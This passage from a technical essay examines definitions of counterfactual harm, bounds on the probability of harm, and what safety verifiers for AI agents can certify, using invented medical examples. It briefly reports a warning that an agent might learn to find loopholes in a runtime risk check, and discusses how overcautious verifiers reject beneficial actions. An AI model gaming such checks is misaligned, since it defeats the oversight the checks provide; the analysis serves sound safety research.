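People who know the mechanism are best placed to supply such grounds. A pharmacologist might have blood tests showing that at most 3% of patients can have a dangerous reaction to a drug, along with biological reasons to think it can't kill in any other way. H is then at most 0.03, whatever the correlation. An engineer might know from a machine's design that a fault adds a fixed offset and doesn't scale the command. A statistician can work out what follows from these claims but can't get them from the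 outcome data. A developer seeking approval has an incentive to choose a favourable number, so a reviewer should ask for the blood tests or design documents, and for the value at which the safety claim would fail.

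## Does another definition of harm avoid the problem?

Counterfactual harm is hard to measure because it compares what happens to the same patient under two actions. Critics have proposed definitions that drop this comparison or make it differently. The two treatments from the first example are a good test of each definition. Both have a death rate of 20%, compared with 50% for untreated patients, but only treatment 2 kills people who would have lived without it.

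### Harm as lower expected utility

The simplest alternative is interventionist harm. An action is harmful in this sense if people have a lower expected utility under it than under the default:

E[U ∣ do(a)] < E[U ∣ do(ā)].

If only survival matters, this means that r_a is greater than r_ā. A trial of the two actions can show whether this is true without any assumption about a coupling. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) attributes the term to Sarvet and Stensrud. Dawid and Senn defend the corresponding rule that doctors should treat whenever treatment improves the average outcome.

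By this definition, neither treatment is harmful and the two are equally good. A defender of the definition can argue that this is the right answer because nobody can tell in advance who is allergic to treatment 2. Every patient therefore faces a 20% risk of death with either treatment, and a patient who cares only about surviving has no reason to prefer treatment 1.

Watson and Beckers divide these four statisticians' objections to counterfactual harm into two groups. The ethical objections concern the use of "no treatment" as the default. The practical objections are that the probabilities of benefit and harm are usually unknown, so doctors can rarely use a rule based on them to decide what to do.

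When the outcome is life or death, the two approaches disagree only if harm counts for more than benefit, because benefit minus harm is just the difference in death rates. If harm gets an extra weight λ, the rule is to treat when the probability of benefit exceeds (1 + λ)H, or equivalently when

H < (r_ā − r_a)/λ.

Treatment 1 passes for any λ, because its H is 0. Treatment 2 has an H of 0.1 and lowers the death rate by 0.3, so it passes only if λ is below 3.

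### Three tuberculosis treatments in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud argue that counterfactual harm can also lead to inconsistent advice when there are more than two options. In their invented example, patients with latent tuberculosis have three options and six possible outcomes.

| Outcome, from worst to best | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Death within a year | 1/6 | | |
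| 2. Tuberculosis resistant to strong antibiotics | | 1/2 | |
| 3. Tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics | | | 5/6 |
| 4. Latent tuberculosis | 5/6 | | |
| 5. Cured, with side effects | | 1/2 | |
| 6. Cured, without side effects | | | 1/6 |

Suppose doctors replace the current treatment whenever at least as many patients would gain from the change as would lose.

- **From no treatment to strong antibiotics.** A patient loses only if she would have had latent tuberculosis untreated and gets the resistant form instead. Half of patients get the resistant form, but up to a sixth of all patients could be people who would otherwise have died, and they gain. Between 1/3 and 1/2 of patients therefore lose, and the rest gain, so the doctors switch.
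- **From strong to weak antibiotics.** A patient loses only if the strong drugs would have cured her and the weak ones don't. The share who lose is again between 1/3 and 1/2, so the doctors switch again.
- **From no treatment to weak antibiotics.** A patient gains only if she would have died untreated or if the weak drugs cure her, which is true of at most 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 of patients. At least two thirds would have been better off with no treatment.

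After two approved changes, the doctors have a treatment that is worse for most patients than the one they started with. Under the same rule, they would now stop treating, and then start again with strong antibiotics. This happens under any coupling, although gains and losses can tie in the first two comparisons under the most harmful pairing of outcomes.

Sawant and Stensrud say the cycle arises because the rule counts patients and ignores how much each one gains or loses. Avoiding death counts the same as avoiding nausea. Expected utility avoids the cycle because it gives each option a single number, but the order depends on the utilities. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, the average utilities are about 4.2 for no treatment, 6 for strong antibiotics and 5 for weak ones. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the averages are about 6.7, 5 and 5.8, which reverses the order.

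The example is a good objection to ranking treatments by the number of people they harm, but a much weaker one against the proposal from Richens and colleagues. Their harm-penalised utility accounts for the size of each loss. With a fixed default, it also gives each option a single number, so no cycle is possible. Even if each newly adopted treatment becomes the next default, the rule allows a change only when expected utility rises, so the doctors can never return to the treatment they started with.

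The choice of default still matters a lot. Suppose the utilities are the numbers 1 to 6 in the table. All three options then average 3.5, and each harms some patients compared with either of the others. An agent that gives harm any extra weight will therefore stay with the default, whether current practice is to leave patients untreated or to prescribe strong antibiotics.

### What can go wrong after a shift

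Richens and colleagues argue against judging actions by their outcomes alone. They call an objective *factual* if it is the expected value of some function J(a, x, y) of the action, the context and the outcome. Expected utility is a factual objective, and so is a reward learned from human feedback on these three variables.

Their theorem uses three definitions:

- An action is strictly harmful if another action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm.
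- The user's utility is outcome dependent for a set of actions if, for any two of them, the best result of either is better than the worst result of the other.
- An outcome shift changes the mechanism or the noise that produces the outcome, and nothing else.

The theorem is then:

> Suppose that, in some context, the user's utility is outcome dependent for the default action and two other actions. Then, for any factual objective J, there is an outcome shift after which a policy that maximises J can be strictly harmful.

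If J is the user's own utility, one action besides the default is enough. By contrast, an agent that maximises expected utility minus λ times expected harm, with λ positive, never takes a strictly harmful action in any environment.

The two treatments show how the proof works. Suppose a hospital trains an AI system to avoid treatment 2 by counting a death after it as worse than a death after treatment 1. The system chooses treatment 1, as intended. Now suppose the mechanism of treatment 1 changes, so that the 20% who die after it are all people who would have lived untreated. Its H rises from 0 to 0.2, while treatment 2 still has an H of 0.1. Neither death rate has changed, so retraining makes no difference, and the system keeps choosing treatment 1 even though it is now the more harmful one. Reversing the penalty would fix this but lead to the wrong choice in the original environment.

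The theorem, as stated, omits a necessary exception. An objective that rewards only the default action never leads to a strictly harmful choice, because the default does no harm compared with itself. The proof concerns the choice between the other two actions. The exception has little practical use, since here such an objective would leave everyone untreated, and half of them would die.

Supporters of interventionist harm could reply that the theorem assumes the disputed definition. The same share of patients die before and after the shift, so someone who judges treatments by expected utility sees nothing wrong with the system's choice. Supporters could add that the theorem proves only that a bad shift exists, not that one is likely.

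Agents that do take counterfactual harm into account also face a problem. Richens and colleagues assume that such an agent knows the causal model of each environment. But the environments before and after the shift produce identical outcome data, so an agent that learns only from outcomes couldn't tell them apart, whatever its objective. The theorem is a good argument that avoiding counterfactual harm requires knowing the mechanisms, but a counterfactual objective doesn't provide that knowledge.

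### Harm as actual causation

Other critics think the counterfactual comparison is too simple. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and if Alice hadn't, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Bob would have been no better off without Alice's theft, yet most people would say that she harmed him. Philosophers call this preemption, because Alice's act preempts another cause of the same result.

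Beckers, Chockler and Halpern base their definition of harm on actual causation, meaning what caused what in a particular case. Richens and colleagues, who reject the definition, summarise it in conditions that apply once the causal model and the value of the noise are fixed. An action a with outcome y harms someone if:

1. Her utility is below a default level d, which stands for what she could reasonably expect.
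2. There is an alternative action a′ and a better outcome y′ such that doing a rather than a′ caused y rather than y′. To check this, one replaces a with a′ and may hold any other variables at the values they actually had. If some choice of variables leads to y′, then a was a cause.

*Strict* harm has a third condition, that with nothing held fixed, a′ would have led to an outcome at least as good as y.

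Bob has no clubs, so his utility is below the default. If we remove Alice's theft but hold fixed that Eve took nothing, Bob keeps his clubs, so Alice harmed him. The harm is also strict, because he would have been no worse off without her theft.

The freedom to hold things fixed can also lead to odd verdicts. In a counterexample from Richens and colleagues, a soldier is drowning and his officer decides not to rescue him. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The second sniper kills him. If we imagine a rescue attempt but hold fixed that the first sniper did not fire, the soldier lives. The officer's decision therefore counts as harming the soldier, even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. The theft of the golf clubs has much the same structure, but the verdict seemed right in that case.

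Richens and colleagues handle preemption by separating direct harm from total harm, as in their story where Alice steals $1 from Bob and so prevents a $2 theft. They compare it with a story where Eve is about to torture Bob to death and Alice, who can't stop her, shoots him to spare him the pain. The two stories have the same causal model with different labels, but people tend to think that Alice harmed Bob only in the first. A formula that takes only the causal model and the utilities as inputs can't match both judgements, so someone has to decide which kind of harm is relevant.

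The example with two treatments has only one action and one outcome, so there is nothing else to hold fixed. A treatment harms a patient if she dies and another available option would have saved her. If the only alternative is no treatment, treatment 1 harms no patients and treatment 2 harms 10%, as before.

The results change if doctors can choose either treatment. Of the 20% of patients who die with treatment 1, all but the allergic fifth would have lived with treatment 2, so treatment 1 harms 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of patients. Of the 20% who die with treatment 2, all but the fifth who are both fragile and resistant would have lived with treatment 1, so treatment 2 also harms 16%. The definition was meant to distinguish better between the treatments, but here it rates them as equally harmful.

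It also requires at least as much knowledge as counterfactual harm. The figures of 16% depend on how allergy, robustness and resistance combine in the same patient, and the death rates alone would allow anything from 0 to 20% for either drug. With more variables, one also has to know how each would have responded, such as what Eve would have done if Alice had left the clubs alone. The calculation also becomes impractical, because it searches over every alternative action and every set of variables to hold fixed. Richens and colleagues report that Beckers, Chockler and Halpern accept this limitation but expect most real cases to need only a few simple variables.

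### Mechanisms that are random in themselves

Unlike structural causal models, the models Watson and Beckers use allow an outcome to remain random even after all its causes are fixed.

These models have to be *causally complete*, which means that they leave out no cause of the outcome. Any remaining variation is then pure chance, and a patient's luck under one action says nothing about her luck under another. The two outcomes are therefore independent once all the causes are given. If there are no hidden causes, this gives single answers:

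H = r_a(1 − r_ā), PN = 1 − r_ā and PS = r_a.

The formula for H is the same as for the independence coupling, but here it follows from an assumption about how the world works. In *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, Galhotra and Halpern (2024) showed that a similar assumption can allow researchers to estimate PN and PS without an experiment. They consider it reasonable when all the direct causes can be observed, but warn that it is not always appropriate, because a hidden factor may affect the outcome under several settings of the outcome's causes.

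The formula gives 0.1 for both treatments. This is correct for treatment 2 but wrong for treatment 1, which harms nobody. The error arises because a model with only the treatment and the outcome omits the hidden traits in the original story.

Suppose instead that whether an untreated patient survives were pure chance. Treatment 1 still cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, who have an even chance of dying with or without it. The model is now complete once it includes who is resistant, and H is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1. The drug has no effect on the resistant patients' chances, but 10% of all patients count as harmed because they die with the drug and would, by chance, have survived without it. This hardly seems like harm done by the drug, and doctors who prefer treatment 1 because it never hurts anyone would presumably still prefer it.

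Watson and Beckers acknowledge that H can be positive even for a treatment that improves everybody's chances. They suggest comparing a treatment's H with that of an ineffective treatment. If an ineffective treatment leaves the risk of death at c, its H is c(1 − c), which is 0.25 when c is 0.5.

The dispute is now about whether a model is complete. It may be reasonable to claim that a model of radioactive decay is complete, but the claim is much less plausible for a disease, where frailty, genes and earlier infections matter and no medical chart records them all. A table of death rates can't settle the dispute, because the same rates could come from pure chance or from hidden traits.

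Suppose there is a hidden trait u, and let b(u) and c(u) be the risks of death with and without the treatment for patients who have it. H is the average of b(u)(1 − c(u)), which works out as

H = r_a(1 − r_ā) − Cov(b, c),

where the covariance is positive if the groups at high risk with treatment tend also to be at high risk without it. Nothing prevents the groups from being so narrow that each patient's fate is certain, which brings back the deterministic response types. In the example, H can then again be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, even in a randomised trial. If the trait also influences who gets treated, the records no longer reveal r_a and r_ā directly, so confounding adds a second source of uncertainty.

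### The margin condition

Random mechanisms allow assumptions that make no sense in a deterministic model. One is the margin condition, which requires that no hidden trait make the outcome certain. In every hidden group, the risk of death must lie between ε and 1 − ε under each action, for some chosen ε. The full condition also puts a similar limit on the chance of being treated, which matters when the analysis uses survey data.

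The condition narrows the range for H because the extreme values require groups whose fate is certain. To calculate the new range from a trial, let d = 1 − 2ε and rescale both risks, so that r′ = (r − ε)/d. The Fréchet bounds for the rescaled risks give a range for H′, and

H = ε² + εd(r′_a + 1 − r′_ā) + d²H′.

With risks of 0.2 and 0.5, the results are:

| Margin ε | Lowest possible H | Highest possible H |
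| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The lower bound rises as the upper bound falls. Anyone who accepts a margin of 0.1 must conclude that a treatment with these death rates exceeds a 5% limit on harm, however the drug works. But Treatment 1 has an H of 0 in the original story, so the narrower range would exclude the true value.

Watson and Beckers warn that a wrong margin can have this effect. Data can show that a margin is too large, but a margin that fits the data can still be wrong. Here, any margin above 0.2 is impossible because only 20% of treated patients die.

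Watson and Beckers tried the method on census records to estimate how often a university degree makes the difference between a high and a low income. They built a model from the data with age as a common cause of education and income, then hid age from the analysis. The largest margin that held in this model was about 0.12, and using it reduced the width of the range for the probability of necessity and sufficiency from 0.161 to 0.030. They acknowledge that this 80% reduction is optimistic, because the model divided people only into those above and below 45. With finer distinctions, some groups would have more extreme chances and the true margin would be smaller.

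Another approach is to limit how much hidden traits can affect the choice of treatment. In a model based on a job-search programme for unemployed people in Michigan, this narrowed the ranges by about 40%. But because the limit addresses confounding, it does not narrow the ordinary Fréchet bounds when treatment is fully random.

### Making a decision without knowing H

Watson and Beckers use another assumption about random mechanisms to answer the complaint that counterfactual harm gives doctors no guidance. They point out that a doctor can justify treatment by showing that H is below (r_ā − r_a)/λ, without knowing H exactly.

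Their case study again uses the drug that lowers the risk of death from 79% to 51% and their invented survey of patients' own choices. They set λ to 2, as Dawid and Senn do, so treatment is justified if H is below 0.28/2 = 0.14.

The new assumption, stochastic monotonicity, is that the drug doesn't lower the chance of survival in any hidden group. This is weaker than ordinary monotonicity, which assumes that the drug harms nobody.

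| Evidence and assumptions | Upper limit on H | Treatment justified for λ up to about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trial only | 0.21 | 1.33 |
| Trial and survey | 0.16 | 1.75 |
| Trial, survey and stochastic monotonicity | 0.115 | 2.44 |
| Trial, survey and ordinary monotonicity | 0 | any value |

When λ is 2, the data alone don't determine whether to treat, but treatment is justified if we assume stochastic monotonicity. Sometimes no assumption is needed. Watson and Beckers calculate that, for figures Dawid and Senn chose to show that H remains unknown, the ordinary bounds justify treatment for any λ below 2.33.

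This is a good answer to the claim that unknown probabilities make the rule useless, but the decision in the case study still depends on an assumption that data can't confirm. The data pass the test for ordinary monotonicity, since the survey's overall death rate of 58% lies between 51% and 79%. Treatment 2 can pass that test too, even though it reduces allergic patients' chance of survival from 50% to zero.

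## What could a safety verifier certify, and what would it have to assume?

A doctor who knows both risks and accepts an assumption about the mechanism can decide whether to treat. A safety verifier applies a fixed rule, often to actions that nobody reviews, and other people rely on its certificate. The claims about harm that it can certify depend on how the specification defines harm and on what the world model contains.

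### Harm in guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is the position paper that set out the combination of world model, safety specification and verifier. It ranks the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. World models range from trained black-box simulators, through causal models that human experts have fully audited, to sound abstractions of physical laws. Verifiers range from ad hoc tests to proofs short enough for people to read and check.

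The paper allows specifications to include counterfactual queries, and one of its examples is a household robot that must never harm people. An appendix adapts Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's definition of harm as actual causation and presents it as a starting point. (Halpern is also an author of this paper.)

Applying that definition requires a causal model with an equation for each variable. The formal definition of a guaranteed safe system, in a second appendix, requires less. In that definition, a world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. A specification assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier calculates or estimates that number.

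If the states contain only what a doctor can record, the three populations in which a drug harms 0%, 10% and 20% of patients have the same world model, so any specification of this form gives all three the same number. It can limit deaths, but it can't measure how many of the patients who died would have lived without the drug.

Either of two changes would fit harm into the framework. A developer could add hidden traits, such as allergy and robustness, to the states. The model would then contain a value for H, the probability of harm, but trial data could not show that the developer had chosen the right distribution of traits. Alternatively, the specification could use the highest H that the two risks allow. The paper already suggests something similar for human behaviour, which is hard to predict. The world model lists possible behaviours without probabilities, and the verifier checks the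 specification for every one. A verifier could treat couplings the same way.

### Bounding the probability of a harmful event

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a check that runs each time an AI system is about to act. They let harm be any event that either happens or doesn't, as long as each theory about the world gives it a probability. We call this event E to distinguish it from H.

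The method starts with a list of theories, each with a prior probability, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. It then uses the most pessimistic theory that remains plausible. Averaging the theories' predictions would be risky, because the true theory might be in the minority.

To find the plausible theories, rank them by posterior probability. A theory stays on the list if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. The bound is then:

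Let p be the prior probability of the true theory, and let α be smaller than δp. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every proposed action, the true probability of E is no higher than the highest probability that any plausible theory assigns to E.

The proof uses the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior, which never rises on average as data come in. A positive quantity with this property has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δp. This bound is greater than α, and the combined posterior used for comparison can't exceed 1, so the true theory stays on the list.

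This result holds even when observations depend on each other, so the agent's actions may influence what it sees next. It assumes exact posteriors and a countable list of theories that includes the true one. Since nobody knows p, someone also has to stipulate a lower limit for it. If p is one in a thousand and δ is 1%, α must be below one in 100,000.

If E is death, its probability under the drug is 0.2 in all three populations. If E is the death of a patient who would have lived untreated, the probabilities are 0, 0.1 and 0.2. But the three populations predict the same data, so their probabilities relative to one another never change. Bengio and colleagues note the same effect for a theory about when harm occurs and another about when a system records it. The odds between these theories stay fixed as long as the recording works. With a small enough α, all three populations remain plausible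 and the bound on H stays at 0.2, the same limit that follows directly from the two risks.

Bengio and colleagues prove another bound for independent observations from a fixed distribution. Their method multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability the theory gives E, then picks the theory with the largest product. After enough data, that theory's probability for E is at least the true one. This bound requires every theory to predict different data. The three populations predict the same data, so their posteriors stay equal to their priors. If those priors are 90%, 9% and 1%, in order of increasing harm, the products are 0, 0.009 and 0.002, and the method picks the population with 10% harmed. If the true figure is 20%, the method will understate the harm by half however many patients it observes.

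Their experiment gave a simulated agent ten possible actions and up to 25 steps. A reward above a set limit caused an explosion that ended the run, so harm was defined without comparison to a default. With α close to 0, the check rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but left the agent with little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution and errors in learned probabilities among the open problems, and warn that an agent might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

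### Verifiers that check causal claims

Some verifiers for AI agents test whether the evidence supports a causal claim before they let an action through. Rovai (2026), in *CIVeX*, describes one for language models that use software tools. A developer supplies a causal graph, and the verifier checks whether the graph and past records identify the action's average effect on a measure of utility. It then returns one of four verdicts:

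- Execute, if the records identify the effect, its lower confidence limit is at least zero and the action's cost is acceptable.
- Reject, if the records identify the effect but the limit is below zero or the cost is too high.
- Experiment, if they don't identify the effect but the action is reversible and cheap enough to try.
- Abstain, if they don't identify the effect and trying the action would be too costly or irreversible.

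For each approved action, the verifier issues a certificate containing the graph, the assumptions, the identification argument, the estimate with its lower limit, a digital fingerprint of the data and a risk figure. In Rovai's example, an agent proposes adding an index to a database. After adjusting for how often programs read from and write to the database, the verifier estimates a saving of 3.10 milliseconds with a lower limit of 2.85, so it approves the action.

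If an action's average effect is negative, a verifier that uses 95% confidence limits has at most a 5% chance of approving it. This guarantee assumes that the graph is correct, that one case doesn't affect another, that the records cover both options for every relevant kind of case, and that the confidence limits are valid. In 1,890 simulated cases, the verifier approved no action with a negative effect. In the 840 cases where a strong hidden factor distorted the records, it did better than refusing every action only because of experiments, for which the benchmark supplied ideal randomised data.

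CIVeX certifies that an action is not harmful in the interventionist sense, which compares only averages. Given trial data on the two treatments from the first example, it would approve both, since each raises survival by 30 percentage points. The risk figure in the database certificate, 0.05, is the action's stated cost, not the probability that anyone is worse off. Acting on the "experiment" verdict would not determine H either, because another trial would only estimate r_a and r_ā more precisely.

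The guarantee also depends on a graph that the verifier does not check. Rovai (2026) shows in *Who Verifies the Graph?* that a certificate can be internally valid even when its graph is wrong.

### Certificates that need no coupling assumption

H can't exceed r_a or 1 − r_ā, and some coupling reaches the smaller of the two. A verifier that knows only the risks can therefore certify H ≤ ε exactly when

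r_a ≤ ε or 1 − r_ā ≤ ε.

The probability of harm must be low if the bad outcome is rare under the action or the good outcome is rare under the default. If a vaccine causes a fatal reaction in one recipient in 100,000 and no other recipients die during the study period, at most one in 100,000 recipients died who would have lived without it. If 97% of patients would die without an emergency operation, the operation can harm at most 3% of patients, even if half die in surgery.

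Another advantage of a certificate based on low absolute risk is that it doesn't require choosing a default, since H ≤ r_a for every default. A certificate based on a hopeless default holds only for that default.

A verifier can also use the two risks to prove that an action is too harmful. If r_a − r_ā is greater than ε, then H is greater than ε in every compatible model. If the risks prove neither that the action is too harmful nor that it is within the limit, the verifier should return "undetermined".

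After a bad outcome, the relevant quantity is PN, the chance that the person would have fared well under the default. If there is no confounding, PN = H/r_a, so a guarantee that PN ≤ ε requires

1 − r_ā ≤ ε · r_a.

This condition is much harder to satisfy. With r_a = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, at least 99% of patients would have to die under the default. Lowering the risk of the action makes the condition stricter. Suppose one patient in a thousand dies with a drug and half die without it. Before treatment, the drug easily meets a 5% limit on H. But if a treated patient dies, the probability that she would have lived untreated could be anything from 0 to 1. So a certificate that an action is safe to take can't rebut a claim that the action caused a particular death.

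### Estimated risks and rival models

A verifier has only estimates of the risks. If each estimate could be wrong by up to η, the upper bound on H rises by η. For example, an estimated risk of 3% with a possible error of 3 percentage points doesn't meet a 5% limit, because the true risk could be 6%.

A stricter limit requires more evidence. If none of n treated patients dies, the risk of death is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A limit of 5% therefore requires about 60 patients without a death, and a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000. This bound applies only to future patients who resemble those in the sample.

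Several world models may fit the evidence. Suppose doctors don't know whether a new infection is mild or severe:

| Candidate model | Risk with treatment | Risk without treatment | Upper limit on H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild infection | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Severe infection | 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The treatment passes a 5% limit in both models because few treated patients die if the infection is mild, and few untreated patients live if it is severe. A verifier that first took the worst value of each risk across the models would pair a 40% risk of death under treatment with a 50% risk without it. It would get an upper limit of 40% and reject the treatment, although no candidate model has that pair of risks. The verifier should calculate the upper limit within each model and then take the largest.

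The certificate must also allow for every candidate being wrong. If the chance of that is at most 1%, the overall probability of harming a patient is at most 3% + 1% = 4%.

### What caution costs

For the treatments with r_a = 0.2 and r_ā = 0.5, the upper limit on H is 0.2. A verifier with a threshold of 0.05 rejects both, including treatment 1, which harms nobody. Patients then get the default, and 50 in every 100 die instead of 20.

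This system never counts the 30 extra deaths as harm, because withholding treatment is the default and no action does harm compared with itself. If treatment were the default instead, withholding it would have an H of at least 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the same verifier could prove that withholding treatment does too much harm. The choice of default therefore decides which option the verifier tests for harm.

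Mistaken refusals are also hard to notice because, as Rovai points out, a rejected action leaves no outcome to examine. In one of his simulations with a wrong graph, preventing harmful approvals took 127 experiments per 1,050 actions, and recovering the good actions the verifier refused took another 614.

Recorded traits can reduce the cost. Suppose doctors can grade patients by the severity of their illness before treatment, and the overall risks are still 0.2 and 0.5:

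| Severity | Share of patients | Risk with treatment | Risk without it | Upper limit on H | Verdict at 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 40% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | Pass |
| Medium | 20% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Undetermined |
| High | 40% | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.04 | Pass |

Now 80% of patients can have the treatment. The high-severity group passes even though treatment is riskiest there, because almost nobody in it would survive untreated. If doctors treat only the groups that pass, 26 in every 100 patients die, compared with 50 if they treat nobody and 20 if they treat everyone. The six extra deaths compared with treating everyone occur because doctors won't treat the medium group without more information about the mechanism.

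The certificate also has to specify whether the limit applies to each group or to the average. Treating everyone would give an average upper limit of 0.06, which fails. In other cases, the average can be low enough to pass even though one group fails.

A verifier could also weigh possible harm against benefit instead of using a fixed threshold. Under the earlier rule that gives harm an extra weight λ, treating the medium group is justified without any coupling assumption if λ is below 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. Treating them would save the six lives, but the verifier would be certifying that the expected benefit is large enough, not that the treatment is harmless.

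### What a stronger certificate has to state

A certificate that goes beyond these limits rests on several statements. Some are proved, some have passed a test, and some are assumptions that a reader has to accept or reject.

| Statement | Support |
| --- | --- |
| Default action | Stipulated |
| Outcome and utility | Stipulated |
| No hidden confounding | Follows from the design if a lottery or fully recorded inputs determined the actions; otherwise stipulated |
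| Coupling assumption | Stipulated on the basis of the mechanism; data can sometimes refute it |
| Independence across steps | Stipulated and partly testable, but a proof can often avoid it |
| Error in the learned model | Tested on new cases; that future cases will be similar is stipulated |

**Confounding.** For models trained on driving records, *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) requires that the recorded manoeuvre carry no information about the world beyond the recorded history. A driver who brakes for a cyclist outside the camera's view breaks this no-confounding condition. *Counterfactual World Models* adds that the records must cover every action the model will assess, in every relevant situation. An engineer can check coverage by counting cases. For an automated system, the engineer can also read the code to see which inputs determined its actions.

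**Coupling.** Some world models include a coupling. For example, *WhatIf* (2026) proposes a model for robots that handle objects, which gives a joint distribution of the outcomes of all the available actions. A certificate that relies on such a distribution should give its source. It is not enough to state that the model learned the distribution from the records, since the records don't determine the coupling.

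An action with a 10% risk might pass a 10% limit each time an agent takes it. Bengio and colleagues calculate that 25 such actions in a row would cause at least one harmful event with a probability of about 93%, assuming the events are independent. Without that assumption, the total risk is at most the sum of the separate risks, so limiting each of 25 steps to 0.2% keeps the total within 5%.

The same addition works for counterfactual harm if each step's harm is measured by comparing "take this action, then follow the default" with "follow the default from now on". Suppose the default actions are replaced with the agent's one at a time, from the first step to the last. If a patient would live under the full default sequence and die under the agent's, at least one replacement must have turned survival into death. H for the whole sequence is therefore at most the sum of H over the steps, regardless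 of how the steps depend on one another.

Some methods rely on the steps being separate. Lally and colleagues, for example, infer the noise for each recorded step from that step alone. But a lasting hidden trait, such as frailty, would link the steps, so what happened at one step would be evidence about the noise at later ones.

Errors in a world model add up over time. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that is wrong with a probability of at most ε per step. If a verifier proves that a policy meets its specification for n steps in the model, the policy meets it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, that is only 37%. This bound assumes that ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that none has occurred so far. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the guarantee falls to 1 − nε, which is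 zero here.

*Counterfactual World Models* separates the error of the residual-reuse rule from the learned model's error in predicting the difference between the actions. The squares of the two errors add, so typical errors of 3 and 4 centimetres give a total of 5 centimetres. More data reduces only the model's error. Certifying that the rule's error is small requires evidence from a simulator, paired trials or knowledge of where the disturbance enters the system.

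A verifier must also specify the conditions under which a certificate applies. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, notes that operating assumptions, uncertainty bounds and causal dependencies often remain outside a world model. Her example is an autonomous vehicle that engineers have validated for certain conditions. On the road, the system must keep checking whether those conditions still hold and determine how any change affects safety.

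### A sample certificate

The following hypothetical certificate covers the medium-severity patients, for whom the two risks alone were inconclusive. It uses a claim about the mechanism, and the limit on H is again 5%.

Suppose a certificate claims that fewer than 3% of medium-severity patients would die with a drug but live without it. It stipulates that the default is usual care without the drug, and that death within 90 days is the only loss that counts. It also stipulates, on pharmacological grounds, that the drug can turn survival into death only through an allergic reaction, which only patients with a certain blood marker can have. These assumptions prove that the share of patients harmed is no larger than the share with the marker. In a test of 1,000 randomly chosen medium-severity patients, 20 had the marker, so with 95% confidence fewer than 3% of the group have it. The certificate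 doesn't need to model a sequence of steps, because each patient receives a single dose and the 90-day outcome includes everything that follows. A randomised trial, whose design excludes confounding, found risks of death of 20% with the drug and 50% without it, but the claim uses these figures only as a check. Without the assumption about the allergic reaction, the share harmed could be as high as 20%, and the drug would not pass the 5% limit. The drug could also exceed that limit if it can kill more than 2% of patients by another route. The certificate is stipulated to apply only to patients like those tested, and it lapses if the drug's formula changes.

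The mechanism claim is a form of monotonicity that applies only to patients without the marker. It is easier to defend than the claim that the drug never harms anyone, because it includes the known danger and bounds its size. A pharmacologist can dispute it by naming another way the drug might kill, without having to argue about a correlation between two outcomes that nobody can observe together.

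The certificate also helps after a death, though less. For the whole group, PN could still be as high as 0.03/0.2 = 0.15, above 5%. If a blood sample shows that the dead patient lacked the marker, the mechanism claim implies that the drug didn't kill her. If she had the marker, PN could be anything up to 1.

### Any compatible model, or the chosen one

A certificate that reads "H ≤ 0.05, proved" can mean that the bound holds in every causal model that fits the evidence and the stated assumptions, or only that it holds in the model the developer chose.

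If a patient's risk is 0.2 with treatment and 0.5 without it, a verifier could prove that H = 0 in the two-outcome Gumbel-max model, or that H = 0.1 in a model with independent outcomes. Both proofs would be correct, but the evidence alone shows only that H is at most 0.2.

A claim about "every compatible model" should also state its assumptions, because each new assumption removes some models. If a developer requires counterfactual stability, every remaining model gives H = 0 for this treatment. The developer could then advertise that H = 0 in all compatible models, even though the assumption alone lowered the limit from 0.2 to 0. The default bounds from Lally and colleagues should likewise be reported with their assumptions.

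A verifier can report two limits on H, one from the evidence alone and one that adds the coupling assumption. For the medium-severity patients in the sample certificate, these are 20% and 3%. A reviewer who doubts the pharmacology behind that assumption then knows to use the 20% limit.
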